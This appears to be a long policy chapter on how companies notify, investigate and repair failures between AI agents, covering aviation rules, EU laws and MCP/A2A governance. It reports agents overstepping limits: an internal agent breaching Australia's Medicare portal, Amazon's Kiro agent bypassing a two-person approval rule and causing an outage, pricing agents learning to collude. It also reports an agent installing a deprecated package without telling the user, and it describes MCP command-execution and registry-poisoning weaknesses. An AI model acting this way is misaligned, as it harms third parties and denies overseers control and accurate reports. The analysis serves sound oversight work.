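A safety regulator is unlikely to step in over the delivery date of a box of hinges. For losses of that kind, the furniture maker can count on a repair only if someone has promised one in a contract, and even then a court may award money instead of ordering the repair.

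## Notifying, investigating and reporting incidents together

A promise to repair an interface is worth little until somebody reports that the interface has failed. In the hinge orders, the furniture maker sees the late deliveries and the supplier can change the order agent, so the first has to tell the second. They then have to find out what happened together, although each may suspect that the other is preparing a claim. The work falls into seven steps:

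1. *Contain the connection.* Either company pauses automatic orders, and people place them by hand.
2. *Preserve the records.* Both companies copy their logs, specifications and settings before anyone changes an agent.
3. *Notify the party able to act.* The notice goes out before anyone is sure of the cause.
4. *Name one lead investigator.*
5. *Agree on a joint finding*, which includes a list of possible repairs.
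6. *Report to authorities*, if the law requires it.
7. *Track the repair* until the agents pass a joint test.

Legal deadlines can disturb this order. If an authority wants a report within days, the companies send what they know and complete it later.

### Stopping the damage without losing the evidence

A pause has to apply to the agents on both sides, because if only the purchasing agent stops, the order agent may keep shipping orders it has already accepted. In a marketplace, the operator can also step in. Reid and colleagues describe sales agents that each learn to match the others' price rises, although nobody told them to collude. In their example, the sellers must inform the marketplace and withdraw their agents. If the sellers miss the pattern, the marketplace's own monitoring detects it and automatically suspends the agents.

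A hurried repair is the main threat to the evidence. If an engineer at the supplier corrects the date field on the first evening, nobody can re-run the case with the agent that failed. Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities about a serious incident before investigating in any way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Disconnecting an agent doesn't alter it, so the first two steps rarely conflict. The companies should also ask their vendors to keep records of the incident, since a vendor may delete old logs on a schedule.

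### The aviation rule on notifying others

The clearest legal model for the third step is section 5.57 of title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, in eCFR's *Safety Management Systems*. It covers airlines, charter and air-tour operators, and certain aircraft manufacturers, many of which have until May 2027 to comply. If one of them identifies a hazard in its operating environment, it must notify any "interfacing person" that, to the best of its knowledge, could address the hazard or reduce the risk. Interfacing persons are those who contribute to the safety of its products or services.

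A hazard is a condition or object that could foreseeably cause or contribute to an accident or incident. It counts as a hazard even if nobody has been hurt and every part meets its specification, so the rule suits interface failures well.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers (FAA, 2024) gives an example of a hazard that involves three companies. In daylight, a pilot notices that the flight management system has made a wrong turn on the approach to an airport surrounded by high ground, and the crew corrects the course. The airline realises that a crew might not notice the same turn at night, and decides that the aircraft's manufacturer is best placed to deal with the hazard. It sends the manufacturer a one-sentence notice giving the aircraft model, the serial number, the approach and the point where the turn went wrong. The manufacturer investigates, decides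 that the supplier of the flight management system is better placed, and passes the notice on. At that point, the airline and the manufacturer have done everything that section 5.57 requires.

Section 5.57 doesn't order the recipient of a notice to repair anything, so nobody in this example has done so. Another part of the regulation partly fills this gap. The first draft required companies to have a procedure for receiving notices but not to act on them. FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, which explains the final rule, says that companies under the regulation must investigate every notice and address it through their own safety procedures. But the regulation doesn't cover the supplier, so the notice goes to the one company in the example that the regulation doesn't require to investigate. The FAA can order repairs to unsafe aircraft under other rules. The airline must still control its own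 risk, for instance by warning its pilots about that approach.

The rule also sets no deadline and doesn't require notice to everyone who may be affected. In another FAA example, an air ambulance company finds that the terrain warnings in one of its helicopters are sometimes barely audible. It calls the helicopter's manufacturer and learns that a previous owner had the warning unit installed later, so it finds and notifies the unit's maker instead. It doesn't have to tell other operators that fly with the same unit, because they contribute nothing to the safety of its own flights. For the same reason, manufacturers don't usually have to notify their customers under section 5.57. A supplier of hinges that discovered the date mismatch could use this gap to stay silent, so an interface agreement should require each side to notify the other.

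### Secrets in the notice

Companies that commented on the draft worried about trade secrets and lawsuits. The rule doesn't stop a company from publishing a hazard that another company has told it about. The FAA conceded that it couldn't protect information passed between private companies, and suggested non-disclosure agreements. It expected few difficulties, because a notice only has to describe the hazard. It reasoned that a company that can't describe a hazard without revealing secrets is probably in the best position to fix it.

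This reasoning is weaker for interfaces. The fault in the hinge orders is a difference between two specifications, so a full description has to quote a line from each. Neither company can remove the problem by keeping its own line secret.

The FAA also allows a company to leave out any measures it has already taken. Trading partners should include them, because if the supplier has changed its agent without saying so, the furniture maker may change its own agent too, and the next hinges will arrive three days early. A useful notice therefore describes the symptom, identifies the orders affected and lists everything the sender has paused or changed, but it can leave out the cause.

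US law protects certain safety information from public-records requests if a company gives it to the FAA voluntarily, but not if the report is compulsory. The agency still removes trade secrets before releasing compulsory reports. The Cargo Airline Association, a trade group, also feared that compulsory notices would discourage voluntary reporting. A government that makes AI incident reports compulsory should use the same law to protect the information in them from public-records requests.

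### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Nobody had authorised the agent to get in, so this was a security breach rather than an interface failure, but it shows how late notice affects the party that has to make the repair. Most of the dates below come from government emails and text messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The last comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

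| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
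| 22 September | The agency first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

A duty to notify would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know about the breach. It found the evidence by reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, which it could do only because it had kept the records. The next 29 days were avoidable. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before sending a detailed account, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Meanwhile, the agency had no warning from OpenAI about a hole that other intruders might also have found, so the notice should come before the investigation.

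The receiving side also lost time. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 12 days to ask for details. Notices need to go to an address that somebody monitors, which trading partners can exchange before anything goes wrong.

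Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response.

### One investigator and one finding

If the furniture maker and the supplier investigate separately, each will probably write a report that clears its own agent. One person should lead a joint investigation, with access to both companies' records. If only a few boxes are late, the interface owner's contact can lead. If the loss is large or the companies disagree about the facts, a neutral engineer whom they named in advance should lead. The engineer can read both specifications under a confidentiality agreement and quote only the relevant lines, which addresses most concerns about trade secrets.

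Air accident investigation in the United States offers a model. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads, and the airline and manufacturers contribute technical staff who know the equipment, but can't send lawyers or insurers. Nobody may use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although courts can see the investigators' factual records. This rule encourages companies to help explain a crash, while victims can still get the facts. Two trading companies can't impose such a rule on courts, but they can agree not to use the investigator's conclusions against each other.

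*Legal privilege* generally keeps confidential communications between a client and a lawyer out of court. Companies often have their lawyers commission an investigation so that the results stay private, but sharing them with a trading partner can forfeit the protection. The tactic is also unreliable. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a consultant's report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit. The furniture maker and the supplier should instead write a joint record of the facts, assuming that a judge may read it. Each can keep its own legal advice separate and private.

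Because companies may fear admitting fault, their contract should state that neither sending a notice nor helping with an investigation counts as an admission. This clause binds only the companies that sign it. In the garden case, it would not stop the injured neighbour from using a notice that the mower's maker had sent to the monitoring company. Careful wording helps more. A notice can state facts that will come out anyway, such as "Our mower started while someone was in the garden, and the last report was 'clear'", and leave out conclusions that nobody can support on the first day, such as "our software failed to check".

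The FAA tells companies to concentrate on what went wrong and not on who caused it. Companies can follow this advice in a joint finding by setting out an agreed timeline, comparing each agent's conduct with its specification, and listing the changes that would have prevented the harm and who controls each one. If they still disagree on some point after a fixed period, say ten working days, they should include both versions and issue the finding anyway. They should correct the date field without waiting to agree on why the specifications differ.

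### Four European duties

Several EU laws already require notice or help after an incident, and they can apply to AI agents.

| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start date | Does it apply if no system malfunctioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 13 | A manufacturer finds a vulnerability in a component of its product | On finding it, with no fixed number of days | The component's maker or maintainer | 11 December 2027 | Only if an attacker could exploit the mismatch |
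| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident has a proven or reasonably likely link to a high-risk AI system | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The market surveillance authority where it happened | In practice, when the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if the harm is serious enough |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | A company that processes personal data for another learns of a data breach | Without undue delay | The company it works for | 25 May 2018 | Only if the failure exposes, alters or destroys personal data |
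| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Article 30 | A financial firm has an incident related to a technology supplier's service | None in the article; the contract can set one | The financial firm, which receives help | 17 January 2025 | Probably |

The *Cyber Resilience Act*, which covers products with digital elements, goes further than the aviation rule. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must also deal with it in its own product, and must share any fix it develops with the component's maker. But a vulnerability is a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, so the mismatch over the meaning of "deadline" doesn't count as a vulnerability. The duty is also limited to components built into a product. The furniture maker's agent is not a component of the supplier's agent, and an agent that an assistant finds in a registry probably isn't a component of the assistant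 either.

The *AI Act* has the most suitable trigger. Its definition of a serious incident covers incidents as well as malfunctions, and an indirect link to the harm is enough. The harm must be grave, such as a death, serious damage to someone's health or property, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a late delivery of hinges wouldn't qualify. The main weakness for interface failures is that each provider judges the link to its own system. If all three agents in the garden were high-risk systems, the authority could receive three reports giving different causes, or none if each company decided that another was responsible. Businesses that use a high-risk system must immediately tell its provider about a serious incident, but nobody has to tell the providers of the other agents.

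Under the *GDPR*, a breach of security that affects personal data triggers notification. Two agents can cause such a breach while following their specifications, for example if the first passes on customer records without the restrictions attached to them and the second publishes them. The duty in the table applies only to a company that processes data on another company's behalf, which must notify that company. Two trading partners that each decide how to use the data don't owe each other this notice.

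*DORA* requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have contracts under which their technology suppliers help with incidents, either free or at a price set in advance. It doesn't require a notice here. The incident must compromise the security of the firm's systems, and the law defines security broadly enough to include the integrity of data. The incident must also relate to the supplier's service, but the supplier can't refuse to help on the ground that its own agent worked correctly. Of the four, this requirement is the most useful for companies outside finance to copy into a contract.

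None of these laws would make the furniture maker and the supplier tell each other about late hinges.

Australia may add another duty. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review that followed the Medicare breach. One is to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The review sets no rule and no start date, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out. But the government plans to make reporting compulsory and create a regulator, according to the Reuters story in The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's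 Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the plans include "significant penalties", and legislation could come in 2027. Lawmakers can still choose what triggers the duty to report. If the trigger is misbehaviour by an agent, companies will have no reason to report failures in which every agent did as it was told. A trigger based on harm, or on a foreseeable risk of harm as in aviation, would include those failures.

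### Duplicate and contradictory reports

A bank whose agents leaked customer records could have to report separately to its financial supervisor and the data protection authority, and later perhaps to an AI regulator. The company on the other side of the connection may have to file its own reports. Each authority has its own form and deadline, so the same event can appear as a supplier's failure in one report and a customer's error in another.

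The two companies can prevent much of this by giving the incident one reference number and attaching the same factual timeline to every report. Each company then adds only what its own regulator asks for. If the joint finding isn't ready, the first report should give the cause as unknown, because adding a cause later is easier than retracting a wrong one. The AI Act explicitly allows an incomplete first report. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point for several kinds of incident report. This would reduce paperwork but wouldn't by itself make two companies' accounts agree.

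Public databases have a similar problem. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from the two main public collections of AI failures. As a check, it compared the incidents with "agent" in the title. One collection had 20 and the other had 16, but only six appeared in both. Adding up the entries in both collections would therefore count some incidents twice, while relying on one would miss many of the others.

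### Sharing reports beyond the two companies

The helicopter example showed how a rule can leave out other users of the same equipment. To remedy this in environments with shared rules, such as a marketplace, Reid and colleagues propose making every participant report incidents to the others. A failure that spreads through many agents may become visible inside only one company, and without a report, the rest may not hear of it or may have to rediscover it when it reaches their own systems. If 40 pairs of companies on a marketplace have the same ambiguous date field, a report from the first pair to work out the problem could spare the other 39 a year of late deliveries.

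Reid and colleagues also recommend that participants agree in advance on a joint response plan for data leaks. A plan for late hinges would need much the same contents: who may pause the connection, whom to notify and at which address, who leads the investigation, and how the companies handle announcements. US aviation rules already require an airline to coordinate its emergency plan with those of other organisations it works with, where emergency procedures are necessary. Reid and colleagues offer both ideas as voluntary controls, not as proposals for legislation, so a marketplace operator would have to put them into its terms.

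Companies will hesitate to describe their failures to competitors. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation since 1976, and its staff remove names before publishing anything. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. A marketplace could appoint a similar neutral body to receive reports and publish only the type of mismatch and the repair. In a small market, though, traders may guess who was involved from the product alone.

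Shared reports are useful only if they contain the right information. Wang and colleagues found that neither public collection records any of the following:

- how much autonomy the agent had
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether there was a checkpoint at which a person could intervene
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who bore the harm

The last field matters because the victim may have no connection to either company. In one of their cases, an agent exploring a booking system for a user removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't restore the stranger's place. A notice sent only to the system's operator and the user would not have reached the stranger.

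Even with these additions, the databases would be a poor source on interface failures. Wang and colleagues studied breakdowns between agents and people, so they included failures between agents only if the consequences reached people. None of their 695 incidents involved agents acting for parties with conflicting interests. The collections depend on public reports, and companies seldom publicize problems such as a confusing date field, so this absence doesn't show that such failures are rare. Anyone recording an interface failure would also need to identify both agents and the version of their agreement, quote the two meanings that differed, and state who could change each side and whether anyone did.

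### Keeping the case open until the repair works

Many incident procedures end with a report, and the aviation example ends even earlier, when the second notice goes out. Airlines and manufacturers must keep their communications about hazards for at least 24 months, which Canada's aviation regulator thought could be too short to reveal long-term trends. A company can use those records to prove that it sent a notice, but not to check whether the flight management system still makes the wrong turn.

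Wang and colleagues describe what can happen if the first incident doesn't lead to a repair. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's access rights while fixing a bug, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve such changes. It deleted and rebuilt part of a system, and a cloud service in mainland China was down for about 13 hours. Amazon had experienced at least one similar disruption in the preceding months, but tightened its review requirements only after this one. This happened even though Amazon controlled the agent, the access rights and the approval rule, and two separate companies would have more opportunities to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem.

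The remedy is a shared list of open incidents, in which every entry has a named person and a date. For the hinges, one entry might look like this:

| Date | Entry |
|---|---|
| 17 March | Second late delivery this month. The furniture maker pauses automatic orders and notifies the supplier. |
| 18 March | Both companies copy their records. The supplier's logistics manager leads the investigation. |
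| 21 March | Joint finding: the agents read the date field differently. The supplier will change the order agent by 28 March. |
| 28 March | The changed agent passes the joint test. Automatic orders resume. |
| 28 April | Ten live orders have all arrived on time. The furniture maker closes the entry. |

The furniture maker closes the entry because it sees the deliveries. If the supplier misses the date in the third row, the entry should go to a director at each company, and the orders stay manual until somebody makes the change.

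## Repairing faults in shared protocols and open networks

A list of open incidents works if one of the two companies can make the repair. Suppose the furniture maker and the supplier use a trade association's order format, as 400 other companies do, and the format doesn't define "deadline". The two companies can agree on a meaning, but every other pair will have to discover the problem again. A lasting repair has to come from the association, which may not have made any commitments to its users.

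AI agents rely on shared standards too. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for an agent to call tools and data sources. A program that offers such tools is called an MCP server. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent find another and hand it a task. Neither protocol defines business terms such as "deadline", so the hinges could arrive late even if both worked perfectly. But both set rules for identity, permissions and connections, and a fault in those rules can affect everyone who follows them.

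### Who governs MCP and A2A

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 and handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. Under the arrangement announced at the time, the Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets, members and new projects, while the MCP project keeps full control of its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

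In early December 2026, the governance rules on the Model Context Protocol's website described a hierarchy. Maintainers look after components such as the software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code for building on the protocol. Core maintainers steer the specification. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision. Seats belong to individuals, not their employers, though the four maintainers at a public discussion in April came from Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026).

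Google launched A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later. By the autumn of 2025, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each had a representative on A2A's steering committee, so their customers at least knew whom to lobby.

### How a change to MCP takes effect

Clarifications and small corrections to MCP go through an ordinary review. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* set out a longer route for anything that changes message formats or would break older software:

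1. A working group agrees to sponsor the proposal. If none does so within 180 days, the core maintainers close it, though a later sponsor can revive it.
2. The author builds a working prototype.
3. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, accept the proposal, reject it or send it back.
4. The author finishes the specification text and a reference implementation. Somebody also writes a conformance test, which checks whether software obeys the new rule.
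5. The sponsor marks the proposal as final.

A change can be "Final" before any product has adopted it, because the guidelines don't require the SDKs to adopt it first. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) also describes a policy of waiting at least twelve months between retiring a feature and removing it. The delay protects companies from sudden breakage, but if the trade association did the same, a "deadline" field that it retired in January would stay in the format until at least the following January.

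McCaffrey, a core maintainer who works at Microsoft, also gives an example of a repair to the protocol itself. Since July 2026, software that follows MCP has had to check which login service issued a response. She says this prevents a class of attacks that rely on confusing one service with another. But Dhamsania (2026) warns in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* that older servers may not have kept up.

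The July release removed several old risks but also put more responsibility on developers and platform operators, according to the security company Akamai, as reported in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026). Kale, who builds agent systems on MCP, agrees in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (2026) that enforcement has moved from the protocol to the companies using it. Those companies need to check the release notes for new duties.

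### What the stewards promise

The governance rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) make the core and lead maintainers "responsible for all aspects" of the project, which seems to include repairing faults. The rules set no deadline for repairs and give users no right to demand them. A separate page on the MCP site lists the core maintainers' duties, which include "long-term restraint in protocol evolution".

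Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* commits the maintainers of its SDKs to coordinating repairs. When somebody reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it and work with their maintainers so that all the fixes can come out together. If the cause lies in the specification, the policy commits them only to discussing it with the specification's maintainers.

Both protocols use the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the work without warranty and disclaims most liability. These terms are understandable, because few companies would lend engineers to a free project if every user could sue over a mistake. It is more realistic to ask the steward to answer each report by a set date and, if it declines to act, to give its reasons and name the party that should act instead.

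### The dispute over "expected" behaviour

The reply matters because a steward can decide that a reported fault isn't a fault. In April 2026, OX Security reported on how MCP software starts a server on the user's computer. The software runs whatever start command is in its settings. This is intentional, but it becomes dangerous if an application lets outsiders influence those settings.

OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this an architectural decision that every developer using the official SDKs unknowingly inherits. OX estimates that up to 200,000 running copies are vulnerable. It repeatedly asked Anthropic to fix the root cause, for example by making the SDKs run only commands from an approved list, and argues that one such change would protect every downstream project.

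Anthropic declined, and flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* reproduces its reply that "this design does represent a secure default". However, that wording became public through OX, and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that Anthropic itself put only the word "expected" on record.

The project's security policy explains that a server somebody runs on their own machine can already execute code there, so the SDK doesn't try to protect either side from the other. Anyone who runs a server with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation themselves. Two projects that build on MCP gave OX similar answers, according to flyingpenguin. LangChain said application authors must check inputs from untrusted sources, and FastMCP said it didn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability.

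| Party | Its job according to the maintainers and framework authors | Its job according to OX |
|---|---|---|
| SDK maintainers | Run the command in the settings, as the specification says | Restrict which commands the SDKs will run |
| Application developers | Check outside input before it reaches the settings | The same, because the SDKs haven't changed |
| Deployers | Isolate the server from the rest of the machine | The same, and disable products that have no patch or keep user input away from them |

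Nobody disputes what the software does, so more investigation won't settle the matter. VentureBeat finds both positions technically coherent. It says Anthropic's best argument is that filtering the commands would either break this way of connecting or move the problem one layer down.

At first sight, the cheapest-cost-avoider test favours OX. A handful of SDK teams could make the change once, whereas OX counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. Of the ten products listed in its report, three had a patch, one had a warning, and six were marked only as "reported". But OX sells protection against the problem, its list shows only the position at publication, and nobody has measured how much a restriction would hinder developers who have good reasons to run unusual commands. As a reasonable compromise, the SDKs could refuse commands outside the developer's own list unless the developer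 switches the check off. An approved command could still do harm, but developers who allowed unlisted commands would know they were taking a larger risk.

OX may also have asked the wrong party. It first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026, about a month after MCP had moved to the foundation. By then, the project's maintainers formally made decisions about the protocol, not the company, though Soria Parra, a lead maintainer, works at Anthropic. OX could submit a formal proposal, but no working group has to sponsor it.

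### One report at a time

If a fault isn't repaired at its source, somebody has to find and report it in each product. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, has done this for a different weakness, in which an MCP server doesn't check where a web address supplied by an agent leads before fetching it. In May 2026 he argued that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams that shared no code or owner would all make the same mistake.

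Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations had corrected the flaw by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. JPMorgan's server had two tools for fetching documents. The bank had clearly thought of checking addresses against an approved list, because one tool did so, but the other accepted any address. According to Mohiuddin, five US federal servers, including one for veterans' claims, still have open findings.

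Five matching mistakes are good evidence that the protocol, or the usual way of building on it, makes this error more likely. They don't show how common the error is, because Mohiuddin was looking for it.

### Rapid Reset

In 2023, the internet industry repaired a protocol-level weakness in many products at once. The weakness was in HTTP/2, a standard for traffic between browsers and websites maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body. A browser using HTTP/2 can send many requests over one connection and cancel any it no longer needs. From August, attackers sent enormous numbers of requests and cancelled them immediately. Cancelled requests didn't count towards the limit on simultaneous requests, but the servers had already begun work on them. Google recorded a peak of 398 million requests per second.

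Because each message was valid, a website could handle every one according to the rules and still collapse. Apart from the malicious sender, this closely resembles an interface failure.

Google, Cloudflare and Amazon had come under attack. They worked privately with other vendors and published the details together on 10 October. The weakness, known as Rapid Reset, received a single identifier, CVE-2023-44487. Web server makers then patched their own products, typically by counting cancellations and closing connections that made too many.

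The IETF didn't have to redesign HTTP/2, because the standard already advised developers to track and limit the use of features that attackers could abuse. Like MCP's maintainers, the IETF left this safeguard to developers, and many had not limited cancellations. The 2023 case differed from MCP's because the companies best able to organise a repair were also among the victims.

Vendors patched their products separately, which left the underlying design unchanged. In August 2025, researchers at Tel Aviv University described a variant, MadeYouReset, in which the server cancelled the requests. Limits on cancellations by the client didn't catch it, so many vendors had to patch again.

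### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

The procedure behind such a joint repair is called *multi-party coordinated disclosure*:

1. *Report.* The finder privately tells a vendor or the protocol steward.
2. *Coordinator.* One party takes charge. It may be the steward, a large vendor or a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. For MCP's SDKs, it is whichever team receives the report. Model Context Protocol's Security Interest Group helps reporters who can't find the right maintainer.
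3. *Search.* The coordinator works out who else has the flaw, tells them in confidence and agrees on a publication date.
4. *Identifier.* The flaw gets a CVE number, an entry in a public catalogue that lets everyone refer to the same problem. As a rule, a flaw that no product can avoid while following the standard gets one number. If the standard permits a safe version, each faulty product gets its own.
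5. *Patches.* Each vendor repairs its own product, and the steward changes the specification if necessary.
6. *Publication.* Everyone releases their patches and advisories together.
7. *Installation.* Each deployer updates its own systems.

The coordinator can't force a vendor to finish a patch. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not one is ready. Attackers then know about the weakness too, and customers can see which vendors have said nothing. A government may add a deadline for its own systems. The US cybersecurity agency gave federal civilian agencies until 31 October 2023 to deal with Rapid Reset, but it couldn't order a private company to do so.

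This procedure also depends on someone accepting that a flaw exists. OX made more than 30 separate disclosures, and the identifiers in its report belong to individual products, not to MCP. (One identifier is listed for two products, which makes tracking harder.) When a steward calls a behaviour "expected", it is therefore also deciding who has to write the patches.

The trade association could handle the ambiguous "deadline" field with most of the procedure used for security vulnerabilities, without the secrecy. The field isn't a vulnerability, so it would not get a CVE number, but the association could number the problem itself, publish a list of which ordering programs read the field as an arrival date and which as a shipping date, and set a day for all of them to switch to an "arrive-by date".

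### Software that nobody maintains

Reporting a vulnerability doesn't get it fixed if nobody is left to write the patch. Zorz (2026), in *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched*, reports that researchers at Glow Labs found AI coding agents installing old MCP servers that Anthropic had published as examples. The researchers found four serious vulnerabilities in these servers, but the maintainers closed their report as out of scope because they had archived the code in May 2025. The maintainers said only that they would consider marking the package as deprecated, which triggers a warning but doesn't prevent installation.

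The researchers looked only at sessions in which an agent installed or suggested one of these outdated servers. In 98% of them, the agent had apparently taken the name from its training data. One agent looked up the package, received the reply "This package is deprecated", installed it anyway and didn't tell the user. Since July 2025, people and agents have downloaded the outdated packages more than 17.3 million times. Glow Labs had seen no attacks.

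Nadav Claude Cohen, a researcher at Glow, says several parties could help. The makers of agent software could refuse outdated servers, but every maker would have to do it. Model developers could update the information in their models, which he considers too expensive to be likely. The package owners could fix the bugs, which he calls the only repair that protects people who keep using the servers. Security companies, including his own, could also step in.

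His list omits npm, the registry that distributes the packages. npm could stop serving them, or serve them only to users who explicitly accept the risk. Either change would break some working systems, but it would reach every coding agent that downloads from npm, and npm would not have to wait for each software maker to act. It would not affect copies already on people's machines.

### Four levers in open networks

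A registry is one of the few places where anyone can act on agents whose owners have no agreement with one another. The alternatives differ in who pays for them and what they cannot address.

| Lever | Who pays | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Platform admission rules | The operator, which can recover the cost through fees, and applicants that have to comply | Agents that connect somewhere else |
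| Defensive checks | Each deployer | The counterparty's agent, and other companies that meet it |
| Population-wide monitoring and pauses | Nobody yet; participants would have to fund it, and paused companies would lose trade | Agents on platforms that don't take part |
| Public authority of last resort | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy | Operators abroad, and agents with no identifiable owner |

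*Admission rules* let a platform operator require a repair as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers put a cryptographic signature on each tool they release, so that an agent can check where it came from. They also describe registries that vet tools and can quickly withdraw bad ones. Current vetting looks poor, since OX says it got a malicious test entry into nine of eleven MCP registries. The vetting workload is also growing. Reid and colleagues cite research by the UK AI Security Institute in which the share of MCP servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% to 62% in about a year. A registry that charges nothing will struggle to pay for reviewers.

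Any deployer can add *defensive checks* today. The furniture maker can cap how much its agent spends and how many actions it takes per hour, and have it treat whatever a remote tool returns as data, never as instructions. These limits should be fixed rules, because agents are bad at detecting deception. In one study that Reid and colleagues cite, agents played a version of the party game Werewolf, which is roughly balanced between competent human players. The deceiving agents won 70% of the games.

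Checks also leave the tool faulty, and they are an expensive way to deal with a widespread fault because every company pays for its own, just as 40 separate repairs cost more than one common order format.

*Monitoring and pauses* would deal with failures that no single company can see, such as bad data that spreads from one agent to the next through a shared tool. When prices fall too far, stock exchanges can suspend trading because the trades pass through them. Reid and colleagues explain that an open network has no such central point. A pause would have to work across several platforms, whose operators have no forum for agreeing on one and no clear legal protection if they go ahead.

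Suppose that pausing a network for a day costs its users $2 million in lost trade but would prevent $50 million of harm if a suspected failure is real. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real failure is above 4%. But an operator without protection receives none of the $50 million it saves, and may face claims for the $2 million if it is wrong. It will probably wait until it is nearly certain, when much of the damage has already happened.

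### A public authority of last resort

A public authority could remove that obstacle by ordering the pause, or by protecting operators that pause in good faith under published criteria. It could also call the operators together, choose who makes the repair when several parties could, and pay for repairs to software that has lost its maintainers. Such funding has a precedent in Germany, which has paid for the maintenance of widely used open-source software since 2022 through what is now its Sovereign Tech Agency.

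Reid and colleagues do not go as far as recommending such an authority, but they describe work that nobody has taken on, including issuing identities to agents. Let's Encrypt, a free and automated service, solved a similar problem for websites by issuing the certificates that browsers use to check whether a connection is secure. No equivalent exists for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to create one. They also warn that such shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents are running.

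The authority's role should be narrow. A regulator that rewrote protocols would be slower than the maintainers and would know less about them. If it paid for every repair, vendors would have less reason to make their own. The authority should act only when a steward has declined to make a repair or missed the deadline, and the fault harms people who had no say in the connection. It should then recover the cost from any vendor that profits from the faulty component.

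Even then, an authority can order a repair only if it knows whom to order. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has more than 1.5 million accounts, but security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them, according to Reid and colleagues. An authority could order the operator to shut the site down, but it would not know whom to tell to repair most of the agents, and any that run on their owners' machines could keep operating elsewhere.

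## Whether interface diagnoses lead to repairs

Even when every agent has a known owner, a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. The furniture maker and the supplier could agree that their agents interpret "deadline" differently, record the finding and fix neither agent, so the hinges would keep arriving late. No published study seems to have followed failures between different companies' AI agents from diagnosis to repair. The nearest evidence comes from older software, railway accidents and teams of AI agents with a single owner.

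### Failures between cloud systems

The closest evidence comes from cloud computing. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examined failures in which two systems each met their own specifications but did not work together, which is almost exactly an interface failure. In one case at Google, a deregistered monitoring tool reported zero usage for the system that identifies users. Another system treated the zero as the expected load and cut the identification system's resources, causing an outage that spread to YouTube and Gmail.

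Tang and colleagues began with 55 public incident reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Eleven of them (20%) described a failure in the interaction between systems, and only four of those mentioned a code change to the interaction. The other seven either mentioned no such repair or said the company would make general improvements, such as more testing. Cloud companies publish little detail, so some may have made repairs that they didn't report.

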